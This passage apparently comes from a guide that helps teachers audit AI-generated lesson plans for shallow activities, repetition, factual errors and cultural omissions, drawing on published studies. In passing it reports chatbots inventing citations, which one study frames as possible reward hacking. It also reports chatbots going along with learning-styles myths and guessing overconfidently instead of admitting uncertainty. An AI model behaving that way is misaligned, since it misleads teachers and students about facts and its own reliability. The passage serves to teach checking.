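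To analyze the causes, students would have to connect pieces of information themselves. They could read a petition from the farmers beside a statement from an official who defended the taxes, and work out which facts the two sides agreed on and where their explanations differed. If they then had to decide whether the legislature should have given the farmers relief, and defend the decision using both documents, the activity would reach "evaluate". As in mathematics, the level also depends on what the class has already done. If the teacher compared the two documents on the board yesterday, the same comparison today is mostly recall.

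These constructed examples show how other verbs can mislead:

| Wording in the plan | What students do | Level |
|---|---|---|
| "Evaluate the Articles of Confederation" | Copy strengths and weaknesses from a slide into two columns | Remember |
| "Create a poster about the three branches" | Restate the textbook's summary of each branch and add pictures | Understand |
| "Debate whether each state should print its own money" | Present the arguments on a card the teacher has handed out | Apply |
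| "Discuss the farmers' petition" | Decide whether the complaint was fair and defend the answer from documents | Evaluate |

The petition shows that the rule can raise an activity's level as well as lower it. The debate on an assigned civil rights issue is the hardest to place. Trust and colleagues put it at "apply", like the mock protest. But students who have to answer an opponent's unexpected point do more than read from a card, so a teacher who knows the class will argue in earnest could reasonably place it higher.

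### One lesson structure for many topics

A plan can pass this check on its own and still repeat the structure of other recent lessons. Trust and colleagues found a standard sequence in plans from all three chatbots: an introduction or warm-up discussion, a series of activities (usually four), and a conclusion in which students reflected on what they had learned. An assessment usually followed, often with extension activities or homework. The lesson on how the three branches of government relate to each other had the same structure as the one on political protest. When a plan covered two or three days, each day repeated the sequence.

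A fixed routine can help students, who spend less time working out what to do when they know how a lesson runs. Many experienced teachers open every class the same way. But a routine becomes a problem when it doesn't suit the topic. A lesson on protest, for example, might work better if it began with a disputed case and left the background until students wanted to know it.

Repeated activities are a bigger problem than repeated structure. Fifteen of Gemini's plans had students create their own hypothetical scenario and use it to analyze the lesson's topic. These were 15 of the 57 Gemini activities that the researchers placed at "create", so over a quarter of the activities that looked most creative repeated one idea with a different topic. Inventing a case for the Supreme Court is a good exercise and demanding the first time, but less so by the fourth, when students already know how to do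 it.

A teacher who requests lessons one at a time won't easily notice this, because each plan looks fine when it arrives. Gemini produced 98 plans, so the activity turned up in about 15% of them. If every new plan had that same chance, independently of the others, the probability of getting the activity at least twice in a ten-lesson unit would be

1 − 0.847¹⁰ − 10 × 0.153 × 0.847⁹ ≈ 0.47

or nearly even odds. Real lessons in a unit are on neighboring topics, so the true figure could well be higher. Trust and colleagues didn't report how often the other chatbots reused an activity.

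Trust and Maloy's later paper, *The dubious use of AI in teaching young children* (2026), points to similarly narrow uses of technology. It describes an analysis of 450 plans with 3,161 activities from eight chatbots, including MagicSchool, Eduaide, Brisk and Padlet's assistant for teachers. Only 10% of the activities mentioned a digital tool, and most of those involved showing a video or presenting slides. Some of Copilot's plans had students post comments on Padlet, a shared digital board, where sticky notes would have worked as well. Trust and Maloy judged that only two of the eight chatbots suggested any uses of technology that made students think critically and creatively. One was Gemini, which suggested that students build their own news site to learn how to judge digital news.

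A lesson can be demanding without technology, so the 10% isn't a fault by itself. The follow-up adds evidence that education-specific tools also tend to fall back on presentations. It provides less evidence about newer versions of the general-purpose chatbots because, according to *Innovation or Imitation?*, a conference abstract for the same project, its plans from ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot were the same ones used in the civics study.

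### Why a model's answers resemble each other

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured the same tendency outside education in *Artificial Hivemind*. They gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as one for a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. To compare the answers, they used software that turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar wording and meaning get similar lists. On this measure, unrelated answers score between 0.1 and 0.2, and identical ones score 1. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82.

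Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that those scores overstate the problem, because two answers to the same request share a topic, a length and a style even when their ideas are different. A metaphor of time as a river and one of time as a thief score about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% of such pairs score above 0.8. Pairs in the original data passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remained after the researchers allowed for this. When they asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the 750 answers compared it to a river. But people have been comparing time to a river since Heraclitus, so without human answers to the same request, nobody can tell whether the models are unusually repetitive or just conventional.

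*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compares people's answers with those of 23 models across 13 languages. Answers to the same request had an average similarity of 0.657 when they came from different people, 0.750 when they came from different models, and 0.857 when they came from a single model. Comparing different people with different models is fairer than comparing many people with one model. On that comparison, the models' answers are still more alike than people's, but the gap is about half as large. Teachers would probably get more variety by asking a second chatbot than by asking the first one again.

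One explanation for the similarity is that people who rate a model's answers during its later training prefer text that sounds familiar. *Verbalized Sampling*, a paper presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, calls this typicality bias and tests for it in 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct. The researchers measured how typical each answer was by the probability a model assigned to it before any later training. The more typical answers tended to get higher ratings for helpfulness.

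The paper also works out what this preference does to a model. Among answers of equal quality, training changes the probabilities like this:

new probability ∝ (old probability)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

Here α is how strongly raters prefer typical text, and β is how firmly the training holds the model to its earlier behavior. If raters have any such preference, γ is greater than 1, and the model gives the most likely answer more often and other answers less often.

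Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lesson could open in three equally good ways. Before the later training, the model chooses a discussion 50% of the time, a photograph to interpret 30%, and a puzzle 20%. If γ is 3, cubing these probabilities gives 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, which add up to 0.160. Dividing each cube by that total gives new probabilities of 78%, 17% and 5%. The model now opens almost four lessons out of five with the discussion, though the discussion is no better than it was. A short request for a lesson plan leaves many such ties, because several openings would usually work equally well.

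Other researchers attribute more of the loss of variety to the training procedure. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) traces it to the part that keeps a model close to its earlier version. When groups of people want different things, this part makes the model produce the majority's choice far more often than the size of the majority would justify. If 60% of raters liked group discussions and 40% liked written work, the model would use group discussions in far more than 60% of its plans. Both explanations could be true. However, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models, on some kinds of text, vary more than the human writing they should match.

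These studies used requests for metaphors, jokes, stories and similar writing, and none tested lesson plans, so the link to Gemini's fifteen scenarios is an inference, though a natural one. There is a close parallel in fiction, where particular models repeatedly give characters the same names. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) mentions that Google's Gemma models use "Elara" especially often.

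Asking a model for several answers at once can bring out its less common ideas. *Verbalized Sampling* found that asking for five answers with their probabilities made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for one answer at a time. The probabilities may not be necessary, because *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for many answers at once did about as well without them. A teacher who gets the same lesson opening every week is probably seeing the model's most common answer each time, and can ask for several openings at once.

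### Whether teachers' own plans are better

Trust and colleagues argue that lessons like these encourage a passive view of citizenship. This is a prediction, since they studied lesson plans rather than students. Their percentages also need some care before anyone uses them to judge chatbots.

Almost any lesson needs some recall. Students can't decide whether the farmers of 1786 had a fair complaint if they don't remember what it was. A warm-up, a short presentation and a closing reflection all count as lower order, so a sensible lesson could easily have five or six such activities for every demanding one. Teachers should worry about how often no demanding activity followed the recall.

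Counting activities also doesn't show how long they last. If a 45-minute lesson has seven activities and the only higher-order one is a 25-minute comparison of two documents, Trust and colleagues' method would count 14% of the lesson as higher order, even though the comparison takes up more than half the time. Their 10% figure could therefore understate how much time students would spend on demanding work, or overstate it if chatbots give such activities only a few minutes.

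The coding also depends on judgment, even with four people checking one another. For example, the researchers coded the list of extensions on British influence as "analyze", the highest level they found in it. But one option was a persuasive essay for or against a British influence, and by their own definitions a student who justifies a stand is evaluating. Disagreements like this could easily move the 10% figure by a few points, but they wouldn't raise it to 50%.

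The study's biggest gap is that it has no human-written plans for comparison, so it can't show whether eighth-grade civics teachers would have done better. One reason to doubt that all of them would is a 1999 study, cited by Trust and colleagues, in which Sultana and Klecker found that first-year teachers often wrote learning objectives at the lowest level of the taxonomy.

The lessons that teachers find online aren't a high standard either. More than half of history teachers have used materials from Teachers Pay Teachers, according to a 2024 report by the American Historical Association that Trust and colleagues cite. Among several critical studies of the site that they also cite, Aguilar and colleagues found that its materials often didn't match the standards, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that its lessons on Martin Luther King Jr. and the civil rights movement lacked rigor. Trust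 and colleagues think the AI plans are of similar quality. The studies used different measures, so they don't show which source is worse. A teacher who chooses a downloaded lesson over a chatbot's plan should therefore check it just as carefully.

In *Bots and Beginners* (Kessner and Kaka, 2025), ten experienced social studies teacher educators rated six lesson plans without knowing who or what had written them. ChatGPT wrote three, and the other three came from student teachers, who had taught them in their final semester of training. A companion article, *Can ChatGPT Make Quality Social Studies Lesson Plans?* (Kessner and Kaka), explains that the plans covered the same standards and the same topics of gay rights, civics and the civil rights movement.

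The raters gave ChatGPT's plans higher scores for clarity, structure and the match between objectives and assessments, and many said they would rather teach from them. In their written comments, though, they preferred the better parts of the student teachers' uneven plans, which had more historical nuance, more demanding questions and deeper work with primary sources. They often called ChatGPT's inquiry activities superficial or formulaic.

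ChatGPT scored higher than the student teachers on the rubric even for inquiry, the area where it drew the most critical comments. One possible reason is that a plan can earn points for containing a clearly laid out inquiry activity, while a reader who imagines teaching it notices how little there is to find out. If so, a checklist of good features is a risky way to judge an AI-generated plan, since chatbots are very good at including those features. Kessner and Kaka conclude that AI did better at the procedural work of planning and the student teachers did better at creating opportunities for higher-order thinking.

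Three plans on each side are too few to generalize from, because one unusually good student teacher could account for much of the difference. The comparison is also only with beginners. An experienced teacher might beat ChatGPT on both counts, or might not write a formal plan at all. Even so, the raters didn't know which plans came from ChatGPT, and their comments describe the same weakness that the civics study found. Kessner and Kaka suspect that ChatGPT's plans reflect the many poor social studies lessons online. They didn't test this, but if they are right, a chatbot's plan may have the same faults as a downloaded worksheet.

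### Auditing a unit of ten lessons

Shallow or repeated activities are hard to spot in a single plan, so it makes sense to check a whole unit at once. The teacher takes the longest in-class activity from each lesson and writes down its type, the verb in the plan, what students will do, and the level of thinking it requires. The teacher lists extensions and homework separately, because a few ambitious suggestions that no one has time for can make the unit look better than it is.

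The unit below, on the founding of the US government, is an invented example, but each kind of activity in it resembles activities that chatbots produced for the civics study.

| Lesson | Type of activity | Verb in the plan | What students do | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Colonial assemblies | Slides | Explore | Listen and copy key terms | Remember |
| 2. Declaration of Independence | Group reading | Analyze | Put a passage into their own words | Understand |
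| 3. Articles of Confederation | Group reading | Analyze | Explain two weaknesses named in a handout | Understand |
| 4. Shays' Rebellion | Role play | Evaluate | Act out assigned parts using a fact card | Apply |
| 5. Constitutional Convention | Role play | Evaluate | Present an assigned state's position from a fact card | Apply |
| 6. Three branches | Slides | Identify | Match powers to branches | Remember |
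| 7. Checks and balances | Group reading | Analyze | Explain an example given in a handout | Understand |
| 8. Federalists and Anti-Federalists | Comparing sources | Compare | Work out where two writers disagree and why | Analyze |
| 9. Bill of Rights | Group reading | Create | Summarize an amendment on a poster | Understand |
| 10. Political protest | Group reading | Analyze | Summarize a case study for the class | Understand |

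Eight of the ten lessons use higher-order verbs, but students do higher-order thinking only in Lesson 8. The second column shows that half the unit repeats one activity, in which a group reads something and reports the content. The repetition is a little harder to notice in Lesson 9 because students make a colorful poster, but they still read and summarize just as they did in Lesson 2.

No study gives a correct number of demanding lessons for a unit, and a teacher shouldn't try to make all ten demanding. Lessons 1 and 6 cover facts that students need later and can stay as they are. It's better to look for places where students already know enough to make a judgment but the plan doesn't include one. By Lesson 5 they have studied the Articles and the rebellion, so they could decide which powers a new national government needs before learning what the Convention chose. Lesson 10 would take even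 less work to change, because the groups already have their case studies. Instead of summarizing them, they could argue over which protest came closest to achieving its aim and what evidence would change their minds.

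## Checking facts, sources and problems for errors

Students can argue well about a protest only if the case study describes it correctly. A chatbot's lesson plan may contain hallucinations, which are false or invented statements presented as true. It may also have faults that a fact-check would not find, such as a problem with two right answers or an activity based on a discredited idea about learning.

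| Error | Check that finds it | What the teacher needs |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | Look it up in a source the chatbot didn't supply | A reference work for names and dates, subject knowledge for causes and explanations |
| Invented quotation | Find the words in the original document | A search engine |
| Invented source or link | Open it and find the passage that supports the claim | A search engine or library catalog |
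| Problem with no answer, or with two | Solve it, then try to defend a different answer | Confidence with the topic |
| Wrong answer key | Solve the problem before looking at the key | Confidence with the topic |
| Faulty or missing diagram | Draw it from the wording and compare | Pencil and paper, plus subject knowledge for scientific diagrams |
| False claim to meet a standard | Find the question that makes students do what the standard requires | The full text of the standard |
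| Discredited teaching idea | Look for claims about the brain or types of learner | Some familiarity with common myths |

### Looking up statements, quotations and sources

*Enhancing Student Learning with LLM-Generated Retrieval Practice Questions* (2025) describes a data science quiz question about a concept that the model had made up. A teacher who knew the field would be suspicious at once, but one new to it might assume they just hadn't learned the concept. Either could check by searching for the term in the course textbook.

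Searches work best for checking names, dates and numbers, and less well for checking explanations. A handout may have the correct start date for Shays' Rebellion, 1786, but include a cause that historians dispute. A teacher needs some knowledge of the period to notice this.

Quotations are easier to check, because the exact words either appear in the document or they don't. If a lesson plan quotes Thomas Jefferson as writing that "a little rebellion now and then is a good thing", a teacher can confirm it in his January 1787 letter to James Madison, which is online. The letter itself is a better source than a page of famous quotations, since false attributions have long circulated on such pages.

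Invented references can be convincing because they are so specific. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different wrong title, and one named Harvard as his university instead of Carnegie Mellon. If two chatbots disagree about a fact like this, at least one is wrong, so asking a second chatbot is a quick first check.

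Asking a chatbot for sources doesn't necessarily make a lesson more reliable. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to 12 versions of openly available models. Some versions had completed only the first of a chatbot's two training stages, and others had completed both. Asking for citations raised the rate of invented citations by 47.8 percentage points more in the fully trained versions than in the others. Asking for a longer answer had a smaller effect, so length doesn't explain the result.

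These figures shouldn't be applied directly to lesson plans, because a third of the questions had no correct source, another third concerned obscure works, and the models were much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Older commercial models did invent many references, though. Naboulsi cites a 2023 study by Walters and Wilder that put the share at 55% for GPT-3.5 and 18% for GPT-4. Teachers should open every link they plan to give students and check that the page exists and supports the claim.

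### Two fraction problems that don't work

Sapkota and Bondurant left two fraction tasks, Tasks 6 and 9, unrated. The faults in these tasks show up only when someone works through the problems, and no search would find them.

Task 6 is about two rectangular pizzas. Pizza A has 6 rows and 4 columns of squares, so each square is 1/24 of the pizza. Pizza B has 3 rows and 5 columns, so each square is 1/15. Students have to find how much pizza there is in total, and the task tells them to multiply the area of one pizza by the area of the other. If the pizzas are the same size and each counts as 1, that gives

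24/24 × 15/15 = 1 × 1 = 1

but there are 1 + 1 = 2 pizzas. The task also tells students to find each area by multiplying rows by columns, which gives 24 and 15. The product of those is 360, although there are only 39 squares. Even 39 is a poor answer if the pizzas are the same size, because the squares of Pizza B are then larger than those of Pizza A. A student could reasonably hand in 1, 2, 39 or 360.

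Teachers can quickly find a wrong operation by trying easier numbers. If there were half of one pizza and half of another, multiplying to find the total would give a quarter of a pizza, less than either piece. Changing "multiply" to "add" would correct the total, but the task would no longer involve multiplying fractions, so it's better to discard it.

In Task 9, a rectangle's length has five equal sections and its width has four. Inside it is a "square" whose sides are 2/5 of the length and 1/4 of the width. If all the sections are the same size, the rectangle measures 5 by 4, and the shape inside measures

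2/5 × 5 = 2 by 1/4 × 4 = 1

so it isn't a square. A teacher who sketched the grid and shaded the shape would see this immediately.

The shape could be a square if the sections along the width were longer than those along the length. In a 5 by 8 rectangle, for example, 2/5 of 5 and 1/4 of 8 are both 2. But the task doesn't give those measurements, and Sapkota and Bondurant conclude that it is vague or wrong.

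The fault is easy to miss because the obvious calculation works. The shape covers 2/5 × 1/4 = 1/10 of the rectangle whether or not it is a square. But students must also find "the side length" and use it to calculate the area. A student who squares 2/5 gets 4/25, and one who squares 1/4 gets 1/16. Unlike the pizza problem, this one is easy to repair. The teacher can call the shape a rectangle, delete the instructions about a single side length, and ask what fraction of the large rectangle it covers.

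Multiple-choice questions can go wrong in the same ways. In the data science study, one generated question left out the correct answer, and another had two defensible answers. WFAE's *Investigation finds faulty lesson plans and unhappy students* (2026) features a reporter who found illogical multiple-choice questions in AI-generated lessons at Alpha School, a private school network. According to the original investigation, 404 Media's *Students Are Being Treated Like Guinea Pigs*, internal company documents acknowledged that faulty lessons sometimes did "more harm than good". The school says the reporting is inaccurate and misleading.

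To check a multiple-choice question, the teacher can cover the options, work out the answer, and then check whether it is among the options. The teacher can then argue for each of the other options as a determined student would. If any of those arguments is convincing, the question needs rewording.

### Answer keys and diagrams

It's better to solve a problem before reading its answer key, because a teacher who reads the key first is likely to follow its reasoning and agree with it. When there are too many problems to solve, a second opinion can show which ones to check. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, compared the answer keys of existing exams with several models' answers. Whenever at most one model chose the answer in the key, the researchers went back to the original exam.

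Checking the questions that nearly every model got "wrong" revealed two incorrect answer keys among the 25 multiple-choice questions on a high school exam. One key listed three sampling methods with the first two swapped. The other questions had correct keys, but were difficult or depended on an image or another question. Disagreement between the models and the key is therefore a reason to check the key again, but doesn't alone show that it is wrong.

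Diagrams can be missing as well as faulty. In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*, three AI judges rated whether mathematics problems were solvable, and one common reason they disagreed was that a problem referred to a diagram that wasn't there. If there is a diagram, the teacher can solve the problem from the picture alone, then from the words alone, and compare the answers. A bar meant to show 3/8 but divided into only seven parts will fail this test. So will a triangle with sides labeled 3, 4 and 8, because the two shorter sides couldn't meet. In science, a diagram can be neat and consistent and still show blood flowing the wrong way through the heart, so the teacher needs to compare it with a textbook diagram.

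### Claims to meet a standard

A plan may name a standard without covering it. Task 6 ends with a claim that it encourages students to use the area model for multiplying fractions, but students find the two areas by multiplying whole numbers, 6 × 4 and 3 × 5. A teacher who read only the description would file the task under the wrong topic.

Teachers can check whether a problem fits a standard by reading the full standard, underlining what students must be able to do, and finding the question that makes them do it. *EDUMATH* (2025), a study of generated word problems, points out that standards are much narrower than topics. Its example is single-step multiplication of whole numbers with results up to 100. A problem about 12 boxes of 15 pencils fails this standard because the answer is 180. A problem about 4 boxes of 6 pencils with 5 pencils left over stays under 100 but fails because it takes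 two steps. A quick check for the topic would miss both errors because both problems involve multiplication.

Current models score high for relevance, but that doesn't show their materials match a particular standard, because fitting the content of a whole unit is a much easier test.

### Learning styles and other discredited ideas

The best-known discredited idea in education is that students learn better when teaching matches their preferred style, such as visual, auditory or kinesthetic (learning through movement). Students have preferences, but extensive research has failed to show that matching lessons to those preferences improves learning. *Educational neuromyths in higher education* explains that such myths usually stretch something true too far. For example, learners differ, but that doesn't mean they fall into fixed types.

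In *Large language models outperform humans in identifying neuromyths*, Richter, Spitzer and colleagues tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 on 20 myths about the brain and learning. When they asked directly whether each statement was true, the models were wrong 26% to 27% of the time, compared with 40% to 60% for people in most studies. *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about popular psychology.

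The researchers then worked each myth into a request that a teacher might plausibly make, such as "teaching resource ideas for my visual learners". The models failed to point out the misconception in these requests 51% to 66% of the time. Asking for an answer based on scientific evidence helped only a little. Asking the model to explicitly correct unsupported assumptions reduced the failure rate to between 14% and 24%.

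The scoring was strict. A model that supplied good pictures and diagrams without mentioning the myth was still marked wrong, even though those resources might be useful to the whole class. A few of the statements, such as one about whether fatty acid supplements improve school results, are also less clear-cut than learning styles. Still, all three models showed a large difference between the two ways of asking. A chatbot that can explain why learning styles are a myth may go along with the idea when a teacher's request assumes it is true.

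Phrases such as "kinesthetic learners", "left-brained students" and "unlock the other 90% of the brain" are warning signs of false claims about learning in a finished plan. The activity may still be worth keeping. If a plan gives the area model to visual learners and a written explanation to everyone else, the teacher need only give both to the whole class. The drawing helps every student because the idea is about area.

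### Why models state falsehoods fluently

A model learns grammar and facts from the same text, but grammar is much easier to learn because the same patterns of spelling and sentence structure recur in nearly every document. A fact such as a person's birthday follows no pattern and may appear only once. A false sentence can therefore be as well written as a true one, so teachers cannot judge accuracy by the quality of the writing.

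Kalai and colleagues showed mathematically that the first stage of training leads to some falsehoods even if the training text contains no errors. They compared writing statements with the simpler job of sorting them into true and false, when half are true. Leaving out two terms that are usually small, the result is

share of false statements written ≥ 2 × share of statements sorted wrongly

A model that can't tell true birthdays from false ones will sort about half of them wrongly. The formula in "Why Language Models Hallucinate" doubles that rate to give an error rate close to 100% when the model states birthdays itself. That makes sense, because 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong for each person. The paper also shows that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model with only the first stage of training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A chatbot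 is therefore likely to be right about the capital of France and less reliable about one small town's part in Shays' Rebellion. Local details like these can make a lesson more interesting, but they most need checking.

Later training could teach a model to admit when it doesn't know. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that this training doesn't fully succeed because most tests of models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 30% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and admitting uncertainty earns none, so a developer who wants high scores will end up with a model that guesses.

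If a wrong answer cost three points, the same guess would earn

0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8

points on average, and it would be better not to answer. Guessing would pay only above a 75% chance of being right. When the researchers told four leading models of late 2025 about this penalty, the models still guessed so often that all four scored below zero on a test of hard factual questions. That means they got more than a quarter of the questions they answered wrong. The questions were much more obscure than most school material, so this isn't an error rate for worksheets, but it shows that models can be overconfident even when they know the cost of a mistake.

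Some doubt that better scoring would solve the problem. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be right about every possible question. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that hallucinations aren't inevitable, because a model can decline to answer. The two positions are compatible, since a model that can't answer every question correctly could still decline to answer some. Another explanation is that people who rate answers during training prefer the ones that agree with them, which would fit the way the models accepted the idea of learning styles.

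Experiments offer some support for the argument about scoring. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for saying "I don't know" cut wrong answers without much loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models. Naboulsi's results are mixed. Later training raised the rate of invented citations from 4.8% to 56.7%, but the increase wasn't concentrated where guessing should have been most likely. Naboulsi concludes that models may simply be following an instruction to provide citations.

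### What web search and supplied documents change

Searching the web or working from a document lets a chatbot draw on more than its training. Several studies have found that this reduces hallucinations, but it doesn't eliminate them. Naboulsi cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues that found error rates of 17% to 33% in commercial legal research tools, which search a database of cases before answering.

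If a search finds nothing useful, a model that tends to guess may still guess. Search also doesn't prevent mistakes in reasoning. The model that wrote the data science question with no correct option had the course materials in its prompt but reasoned about them incorrectly.

A chatbot that can't search the web may cite an article that doesn't exist, which a teacher can discover in seconds. If it can search, the article is probably real but may not support the claim. This error is often harder to see because someone has to read the article to find it. Checking is easier when the teacher gives the chatbot a document to work from, because there is only one place to look. If a quiz is based on a two-page reading, the teacher can mark the sentence that answers each question and remove any question the reading doesn't answer.

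### How often generated materials contain errors

Published error rates range from almost zero to two thirds, mainly because researchers tested different materials and counted different things.

The lowest error rate is from *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*, where 0.1% of GPT-5.2's mathematics problems were unsolvable. But the models in that study wrote only the problems, in text, so it didn't test answer keys or diagrams.

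Multiple-choice questions have done worse. *From Model to Classroom* (2025) asked experts to judge questions written in Portuguese. The experts accepted 73.3% of those from GPT-4o and Gemma 2 and the same share of those written by people, so teachers shouldn't assume that a human-written quiz needs less checking. In the data science study, about two thirds of the generated questions failed to meet the authors' objectives, but that figure includes questions that were correct but trivial.

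*Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) comes closest of these studies to testing answer keys, because giving feedback on an exam also requires knowing the right answer. Two of its authors checked 2,389 pieces of AI feedback on statistics exams and found at least one error in 7.0% of them. Thirty of the faulty comments were on correct answers.

None of these four studies measured errors in history lessons, and none tested the newest models of late 2026, whose error rates are probably lower. A teacher who wants to estimate the error rate for a particular tool and topic could check 100 items the tool generated on that topic and count the errors.

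### Why a small error rate still matters

Even a low error rate adds up over a worksheet. If each item has probability *p* of containing an error, and errors in different items are independent, the probability that a worksheet with *n* items has at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

At a hypothetical error rate of 3% per item, nearly half of 20-item worksheets would contain at least one error (1 − 0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.46). At 0.1%, the rate of unsolvable problems from GPT-5.2, about 2% of worksheets would contain one.

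Real errors probably aren't independent. In the statistics study, the feedback was entirely correct for 13 of the 38 exam tasks, while two tasks accounted for more than 60 of the 167 faulty comments. When errors cluster like this, fewer worksheets contain errors, but those that do contain several. In the most extreme case, a single misunderstanding would make all twenty items on a worksheet wrong, and only 3% of worksheets would be affected. A teacher who finds one error should check similar items closely.

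The average number of errors is the same whether or not the errors are independent. At a 3% error rate, a teacher who used a 20-item worksheet every week for 36 weeks would hand out about 22 faulty items over the year. Spot checks would miss most of them. If a worksheet has one faulty item, a teacher who checks five of the twenty at random has a 75% chance of missing it.

### Using a chatbot as a checker

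A chatbot can check for some errors more reliably than others. *Elementary Math Word Problem Generation using Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI judges were good at spotting incomplete sentences and unsafe topics, but agreed much less with people about which problems were unsolvable or wrong for the grade. *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (2025), a review of research, reports that even the most advanced models then available overlooked the fault in 30% to 40% of nonsensical problems.

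More recent AI judges have made mistakes too. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* reviewed all 1,616 cases in which its three AI judges disagreed about a mathematics item and overturned the majority's decision in 26.2% of them. The judges were small, cheap models and these were the hardest cases, so a leading model would probably do better on an ordinary worksheet.

It's better to check an answer key by pasting the problems into a new chat without the key, having the model solve them, and comparing the results. If a teacher instead asks "Is this key correct?", the model may simply accept the answers it's shown. In a similar test with factual questions, Kalai and colleagues had each of four models answer every question twice and withhold the answer if the two versions disagreed. This reduced errors in all four. It also lost some correct answers, but that matters less to a teacher, who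 can look up the disputed ones. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because both answers can contain the same mistake, especially when they come from the same model.

A teacher outside their own subject can still do many of these checks, because opening links, tracing quotations and comparing a task with a standard require more time than expertise. Judging whether a second multiple-choice option is defensible, or whether a handout gives the right cause for an event, usually takes someone who knows the subject, so the teacher can save those questions for a colleague. If nobody is available, deleting the item is safest, since students will get almost as much practice from nineteen problems as from twenty.

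## Checking whose history and culture the materials present

A lesson on the Declaration of Independence can be free of errors and still leave students thinking that only white men had ideas about the American Revolution. Bias in lesson materials takes three main forms. *Omission* means leaving out a group or viewpoint, and *slant* means presenting one account as the only one. *Differential treatment* means changing the lesson based on a label for the students, such as "struggling school". A teacher can find omission and slant by reading one lesson closely, but has to compare two lessons to find differential treatment.

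### Omission and Banks's four levels

Trust and colleagues checked their civics plans for omissions using a scale by the education researcher James Banks. *Approaches to Multicultural Curriculum Reform* (Banks, 1989) describes four ways of bringing the history of ethnic and cultural groups into a curriculum. The examples below concern a unit on the westward expansion of the United States. The additive example is Banks's own, the transformation example follows one by Trust and colleagues, and the other two are invented.

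| Level | What the curriculum includes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions | Heroes, holidays and separate items of culture | A short profile of Sacagawea |
| Additive | New content and themes within the old structure | An extra lesson on the Lakota |
| Transformation | The same events from several groups' viewpoints | Accounts by settlers, Indigenous people and Chinese railroad workers |
| Social action | All of this, plus decisions and action on a social issue | Students propose new wording for a local historical marker |

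Adding a lesson about the Lakota to a unit called "The Westward Movement" may not change the story. The Lakota already lived in the West, so the unit still follows the European Americans who moved there. Banks suggests that "The Invasion from the East" would be a fitting title from the Lakota point of view.

In the civics study, an activity counted as multicultural only if it included a specific example, so a bare mention of civil rights wasn't enough. The researchers found no multicultural content in 94% of the 2,230 activities. The other 142 included 137 additive activities, four at the contributions level and one at the transformation level. None involved social action.

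Even the single transformation rating seems too high. Gemini suggested that students consider "potential future directions for civil rights activism and policy", which doesn't require them to see anything from several groups' viewpoints. In a typical additive activity, ChatGPT had each group of students study a different protest, such as the 1963 March on Washington or the 2019 protests in Hong Kong. The activity included a wide range of people but gave no guidance on how the participants saw the events.

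The 94% is an average over very different lessons. Education Week reports that multicultural activities appeared almost exclusively in plans for standards about diverse groups. Trust and colleagues list six standards where they expected such content, which account for at most 36 of the 310 plans. If all of the 142 multicultural activities came from those 36 plans, each would have had about four, out of an average of seven activities per plan, and the other 274 plans would have had none. The chatbots seem to have followed the wording of the standard. Massachusetts standards prioritize such content, but Trust told Education Week that many states' standards don't, so teachers in those states may get even less of it.

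Gemini also produced no plans for seven standards, according to the researchers, including ones on elections and political protest. But only eight of its 106 plans were missing, so it must have answered one of the two requests for most of these standards. When the researchers asked for lessons on elections, it declined to discuss them or political figures and recommended Google Search. Google had restricted Gemini's answers about elections in early 2024 in countries that were voting that year. A refusal is easier to notice than a missing viewpoint, but a teacher who plans a whole unit with one chatbot could still end up without a lesson on voting.

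### What the scale assumes

Some educators wouldn't want their lessons to score higher on this scale. In a later chapter, also called *Approaches to Multicultural Curriculum Reform*, Banks describes a heated debate in the 1980s and 1990s. Western traditionalists, such as Diane Ravitch and Arthur Schlesinger, wanted schools to focus on the West because of its influence on the United States and the world. Afrocentric scholars wanted a major emphasis on Africa and African peoples. Multiculturalists wanted to keep a major emphasis on the West, but also teach what people of color contributed to it and the gap between Western ideals and the reality of racism.

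The top level is also based on the assumption that civics should prepare students to act on social problems. A teacher who thinks schools should explain how government works, and leave activism to students and their families, wouldn't fault materials for lacking social action.

The researchers also applied the scale to single activities, whereas Banks wrote about whole curricula and expected teachers to move to the higher levels gradually. A ten-minute warm-up can't restructure a curriculum, so hardly any single activity could reach the top level. The requests also didn't ask for several perspectives. Asking for them does help, but it didn't help much when Maloy, Gattupalli and Trust (2025) had ChatGPT-4 plan lessons on the Space Race for *Whose Histories Will a GenAI Tool Generate?* When they built Banks's levels into the request, the plans included African Americans and women, but mainly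 at the lower levels.

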